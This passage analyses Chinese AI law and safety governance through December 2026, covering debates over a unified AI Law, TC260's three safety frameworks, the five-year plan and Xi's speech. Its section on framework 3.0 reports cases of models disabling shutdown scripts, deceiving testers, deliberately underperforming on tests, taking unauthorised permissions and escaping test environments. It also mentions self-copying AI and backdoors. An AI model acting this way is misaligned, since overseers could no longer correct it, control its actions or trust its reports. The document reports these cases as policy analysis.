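The State Council stopped mentioning a draft AI Law in 2025. Zhang Linghan, who had argued for a unified law, wrote essays for People's Daily and Legal Daily disputing that this was the retreat it looked like. According to Concordia AI, she wrote that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that the new wording pointed to a broader strategy, in which legislators would add AI provisions to laws already under revision, pass small rules for particular problems, and work towards a comprehensive law over time.

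A draft revision of her example, the Road Traffic Safety Law, reached the legislature on 25 August 2026. People's Daily reported in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026) that the draft requires a self-driving car to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules before it may use the road. The manufacturer or importer is responsible for the car's traffic offences, and the public security authorities will lead work on the details. The Model Law has no provisions this specific on cars.

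This supports Zhang Linghan's account of the method. It is harder to know whether the government already had that method in mind in 2025, because the cabinet would have kept revising the traffic law even if it had lost interest in an AI Law. The return of "comprehensive legislation" in 2026 counts in her favour.

Guangming Daily's September 2026 article on AI and cybersecurity law also approaches AI through an existing branch of law. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, identifies the article's author as Professor Zou Zugeng and notes that the Party journal *Qiushi* reprinted it. The legislature had already put AI provisions into the revised Cybersecurity Law, so the subject was a natural one for the newspaper, and its choice does not show that the editors opposed a separate AI Law.

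Two scholars at the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have taken opposite sides on when to pass a comprehensive AI law. In late 2025, one of them, Zhou Hui, said such a law was urgently needed. Concordia AI reports that he rejected developing AI first and regulating it later, and proposed letting the State Council suspend the development or deployment of AI that posed an extreme risk. He wanted strict conditions on that power to prevent abuse. He also acknowledged that legal scholars disagreed about whether a comprehensive law was needed.

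Zhi Zhenfeng told Chen that China should continue with rules for particular fields and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe, meaning when there is a better grasp of how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work. He sets no threshold for any of these, and AI may change faster than legislators can study it. Several experts described this problem to Zhong as the "Collingridge dilemma", in which a technology is easiest to control early, when its risks are hard to foresee, and hard to control by the time they are clear. Zhi also wants to raise filing and safety assessment to a higher legal rank eventually, so he disagrees with Zhou more about timing than about the need for stronger law.

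Dai Xin, of Peking University, suggested in the same interview that the law should mainly settle who decides which questions and by what procedure. Such a law could be short, and it would also settle which authority prevails when two disagree.

### Capability, judgement and task

Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Zhejiang University, published the essay *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century in June 2026. He argues that legislators should not begin with a list of risks, the usual starting point of the debate. He splits the Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng* (智能), into *neng*, what a system can do, and *zhi*, how well it understands, explains and corrects itself. In his view, a system becomes dangerous when its capability exceeds its judgement and someone gives it a task that needs both. For example, an opaque model may do great harm in a hospital but little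 in a game.

Since nobody can directly observe whether a machine understands, Sun would have the law test what can be observed, such as whether a system can explain a diagnosis and remain accurate at another hospital. He sorts tasks into four groups. Courts and schools should put judgement before capability. Medicine, driving and military uses should require both judgement and capability to meet safety standards. Finance and public administration should put fairness and procedure before efficiency. Media and industry may favour efficiency if they respect copyright, truthfulness and workers' protection.

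Sun also thinks public anxiety rests partly on a mistake about probability. People imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all happening together, although that is less likely than any one of them happening. The arithmetic is correct, but a regulator can list many risks without assuming they will all happen together. A regulator who lists ten dangers is guarding against each of them, and the chance that one or more occurs is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one.

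His four groups are closer to the EU's approach than he suggests, because they still sort AI by its use. A general-purpose model could belong to all four. His tests of judgement are more useful, because they would let a regulator treat two medical systems differently depending on how well each can explain and correct its results.

In October 2026, the institute Sun heads, the university's law school and two other institutes published their own draft AI Law. Scholars told Caixin, in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), that the draft protects users while responding to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

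### What "development and security" decides

Almost everyone in this dispute appeals to the formula "development and security". Xu and Zhang use it to reject both a law that only controls risk and a law that only promotes industry, but none of the scholars' drafts was either kind of law.

The formula of balancing development and security does little to determine how strict an AI law will be. Its supporters have used it for three different rules: approval before launch, filing afterwards, and no filing at all for a small service. The same research group wrote both versions of the Model Law and claimed to strike this balance in each. Version 1.0 requires every provider off the negative list to file and gives open-source developers no exemption, while version 2.0 exempts small providers from filing and says open-source developers may get relief. The 2023 interim measures, which set a stricter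 procedure, rest on the same formula.

People have also used the saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security to support different positions. Zhang Linghan quoted it in the Beihang symposium to support lighter duties for companies. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University used it to defend the Supreme People's Court's guidance in an interview with state television, *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026). He said many people had worried during drafting that rules would hold back the industry, and he compared rules to a seat belt that lets the industry move quickly. In the same answer, he defended the exemption for free open-source software as a way to encourage innovation.

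To choose between approval before launch and filing afterwards, legislators would need to know how much waiting for approval costs companies and how many dangerous models a review before launch catches. Xu and Zhang and the symposium's contributors give no figures for either.

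## What had been built by December 2026

While lawyers debated a statute, the Chinese authorities put most of their new AI safety work into documents that companies do not have to obey. They published three versions of a risk framework, included AI safety in the national five-year plan, and added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law that places no duties on developers. The binding rules they issued cover particular services, such as companion chatbots.

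### The safety frameworks

TC260, the standards committee whose technical document underlies the filing tests, released its first general framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), on 9 September 2024, seven weeks after the Party published the Decision. TC260 said it wrote the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal that China had made in October 2023. It did not present the framework as part of the supervision system, although the timing suggests a response to the Central Committee's call.

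Version 1.0 divides AI risks into flaws in the technology, such as biased training data, and harms from its use. The harms include fake news, models that help non-experts design biological weapons, and AI that copies itself, acquires resources and tries to take control from people. TC260 put this last danger under "ethical risks". Its remedies for ethical risks are to filter discrimination out of training data and outputs and to give AI in important sectors emergency controls, neither of which would do much about a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

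The most ambitious measure in version 1.0 is a register of AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a threshold. Developers would have to protect such systems from the design stage on. The register could include a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use, which the filing rules do not cover. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, and it had no power to make anyone register.

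Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, TC260 released it with China's national computer emergency response team, another body under the CAC. It put wider social harms, such as those to employment, in a separate group and introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, evaluators set the level by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Most of the scholars' proposals graded AI by its use alone. Under the framework's criteria, a very capable model that only its developer uses would rate high on intelligence and low on scale, so its level would depend on how evaluators weigh the two.

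The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 of the framework to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies should check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment.

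TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, with much more on AI agents. An agent may have wider permissions than it needs, or it may misunderstand its task. The tools it uses may feed it corrupted data, and an attacker may tamper with its memory. The new version has a similar list for robots, whose mistakes in a factory or an operating theatre can injure people.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also treats some loss of control as a defect in present models. These models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and of models that deliberately did worse once they recognised a test. In other cases, models broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. In the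 preface, TC260 warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and people may lose the ability to foresee or control where this leads. Even so, version 3.0 makes innovation the "first priority", as version 1.0 did.

### How a voluntary framework could become binding

China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpts an interview with Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, who said that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Companies already have to use a TC260 document for the filing tests. The CAC could give parts of the framework the same practical force by asking for them at filing.

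The CAC guided the work on version 3.0 and two of its expert bodies helped to write it, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report, officials from both bodies described what was still missing or planned. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. He also wanted better coordination where AI overlaps with data security and personal information protection. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks. He wanted testing to continue as the technology changes.

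Wang's remarks are strong evidence of a gap because he works for the regulator. They also support the scholars who wanted checks to continue after a service launches, since a model may be running on new components within six months of passing its filing test.

### From the Politburo to the five-year plan

The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Party between meetings of the Central Committee, held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Xi Jinping told its members to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. His instruction was more specific than paragraph 51 because it named three things a supervisor should be able to do. It guides the Party and the ministries but places no duty on companies.

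TC260 published voluntary guidelines on emergency response that September, which help organisations classify AI incidents, grade them by severity and respond. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, meaning those from the most capable models. Concordia AI made a similar criticism of China's first national standards on AI security, which focus on current harms.

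The legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. A new clause commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and "safety supervision" (安全监管), the same four-character term the Central Committee used in 2024. Xinhua correctly said in July 2026 that the revision had brought AI into the national legal system for cybersecurity, but AI Safety in China points out that the clause creates no new obligations for developers and mainly signals policy. A court could not use it to punish a company for releasing a dangerous model.

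In March 2026 the legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030. Ministries have to work towards the plan, but it places no direct obligations on companies. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan and finds much more on safety than the brief reference in the previous one. The government is to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, and to manage risk over the whole life of an AI system. The plan also calls for safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in words very close to those Xi used in April 2025.

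However, the only specific dangers the plan mentions are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, all of which existing regulators were already dealing with. It is less specific about loss of control, although it calls for "exploring pathways" to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people across most tasks. Concordia AI's newsletter describes general wording as sensible for a document that must last five years. General wording is reasonable for the choice of institutions, but it leaves ministries free to spend the five years on the three familiar problems.

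Other officials also discussed safety at the same annual meetings. The planning agency promised faster work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI risks. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, said AI must remain under people's control. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed in People's Daily that several departments jointly manage AI emergencies and hold regular drills. Zhang Hongshi asked for drills in the same newspaper nine months later.

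### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. His speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026), adds laws and regulations to the start of the April 2025 list, before technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi had already asked for laws in April 2025, in a separate phrase, so the change is smaller than it looks. The list now also has a stated purpose, to keep AI "always under human control". Xi added that the faster the technology advances, the sooner governments must improve their measures against loss of control.

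He offered the list to foreign governments as advice for global governance, but two months later TC260 copied it almost word for word into the principles of version 3.0. A domestic regulator can therefore cite the speech as a reason to act against loss of control, which paragraph 51 did not mention, but the speech does not specify what the regulator should require.

Xi also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI. Xu and Zhang gave a similar warning against treating everything as a security matter, but they were worried about Chinese law rather than the conduct of other states.

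### Rules with legal force

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI remained the main rules companies had to follow. A second set, covering services in which AI imitates a person, took effect in mid-July 2026, according to a weekly digest from a national research centre for industrial control system security. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the general approach as "small-incision" legislation, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each new technology or use. It adds that the authorities had begun to move from writing rules to enforcing them.

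Agents do not yet have such a rule. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued opinions on them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers these the first Chinese policy specifically about agents. Such opinions direct government departments and normally do not create penalties for companies. The small-incision method is quick, and companion chatbots raise problems that search tools don't. But the method, like the filing rules, leaves out models without public users.

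### Xue Lan's article in Guangming Daily

Xue Lan's 15 October 2026 essay in Guangming Daily opens with the July break-in and a second incident, in which the leader of another foreign country announced that a frontier model had broken into the website of one of its government departments. Xue does not identify the models or the countries.

Xue then notes that the Chinese and American presidents agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, which took place in mid-September. The United Nations opened its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva on 6 July, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, began work in Shanghai later that month. He concludes that governments have an unusual opportunity to build institutions, but that they are competing with the speed at which frontier models develop.

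He argues that international bodies overlap and that none has combined broad membership with effective rules. He says the major powers are forming rival camps, and he blames unnamed leading countries that deregulate at home while restricting exports and building exclusive alliances abroad. He adds that computing power, data and skilled people are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Because developers train the main models mostly on English and a few other languages, he fears that poorer countries will have their cultures defined for them.

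The same rivalry hampers safety research. The work requires advanced technical skill and is politically sensitive, so the main countries' research institutes have split into the same camps. As a result, Xue says, the world lacks shared technical tools, above all mutual recognition of safety evaluations, in which a regulator in one country accepts test results from another instead of repeating the test. Countries already do this for many electrical goods. Xue wants the new organisation in Shanghai to work on a technical framework for mutual recognition, while standards bodies and research institutes settle the details.

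The proposal would also require changes in China that Xue does not discuss. The filing test mainly covers content, so a foreign regulator would have little reason to recognise the result. China would need comparable tests for dangerous behaviour, such as breaking into servers, and would need laboratories that other governments trusted to run them. Wang Zhiwei's account of the missing routine tests suggests that this would take some time.

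Xue also wants to share open-source models so that countries can build applications suited to their own languages. TC260 warns in version 3.0 that users can remove the safeguards from such models and that developers cannot repair every copy. A safety evaluation of the original would therefore provide little information about an altered copy, and Xue does not suggest how mutual recognition could account for such changes.

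Xue calls safety "the precondition for development", a different emphasis from the older Party saying about failing to develop. He also treats AI as something people have to keep under control, whereas the newspaper's June 2024 article presented it as a tool for protecting China's culture.

### Commentary on supervision at home

Jiang Yong and Zou Zugeng had covered domestic matters in Guangming Daily that September, but they wrote about ethics and cybersecurity law rather than the design of a supervision system. Two articles that Guangming Online reposted from other newspapers discussed that design in more detail.

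Tian Yuan's *夯实人工智能发展的制度保障* (2026) appeared in Economic Daily on 5 August. Tian, a researcher at the commerce ministry's institute for international trade, says China's AI rules lag behind the industry and still have blind spots and loopholes. The Party's study guide had warned of both problems in 2024. Tian proposes a safety governance system for high-risk uses, which he says include generative AI, self-driving and automated risk control. Departments would supervise and enforce jointly, following each risk from first assessment through monitoring and early warning to emergency response. But safety is only the third of his four recommendations. The first includes simpler paperwork for registering AI products, so that they reach the market faster.

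In his People's Daily article of 1 December, Zhang Hongshi gives safety more weight. He wants it built into development tools and computing infrastructure, and he extends companies' duties until they retire a model. He would set the limits of permitted AI with a negative list. The Model Law had proposed such a list in 2023 to decide who needs a permit, along with an office to write it. Zhang does not propose an office.

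*法治护航智能向善 全球共绘AI治理新图景* (2026), by Guangming Online's own reporters, covered a legal forum in Wuzhen. Yu Jihong, president of Beijing Normal University, told the forum that China should quickly fill the gaps in its rules on who is responsible for an autonomous agent's decisions. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at the same university, wanted to add hard law to soft law instead of relying on soft law alone. The frameworks cannot meet either request, because a voluntary document cannot make anyone liable.

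Xue, Tian and Zhang all draw on Xi's July speech, and none mentions the Third Plenum's clause. By late 2026, writers had a newer and more detailed leadership text to interpret.

The table below compares the main elements scholars had asked for with what existed in December 2026. "Law" includes binding rules from government departments.

| Element | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI Law | Absent | Officials had promised faster drafting |
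| AI provisions in existing laws | Law | The Cybersecurity Law's clause places no duties on developers |
| Checks before a public launch | Law | In force since 2023, mainly for content |
| Safety checks during development | Voluntary standard | TC260's frameworks |
| Tiered supervision across all AI | Voluntary standard | Five risk levels since 2025 |
| A register of highly capable models | Voluntary standard | Recommended in 2024, with no figure for the threshold |
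| Regulatory sandboxes | Voluntary standard | Encouraged in version 3.0 |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Policy statement | Voluntary guidelines cover the response to incidents |
| Human control of AI | Policy statement | Xi's July 2026 speech, repeated in version 3.0 |
| One lead regulator for all AI | Absent | The CAC leads on public generative services |
| A power to suspend dangerous development | Absent | Proposed by Zhou Hui in 2025 |
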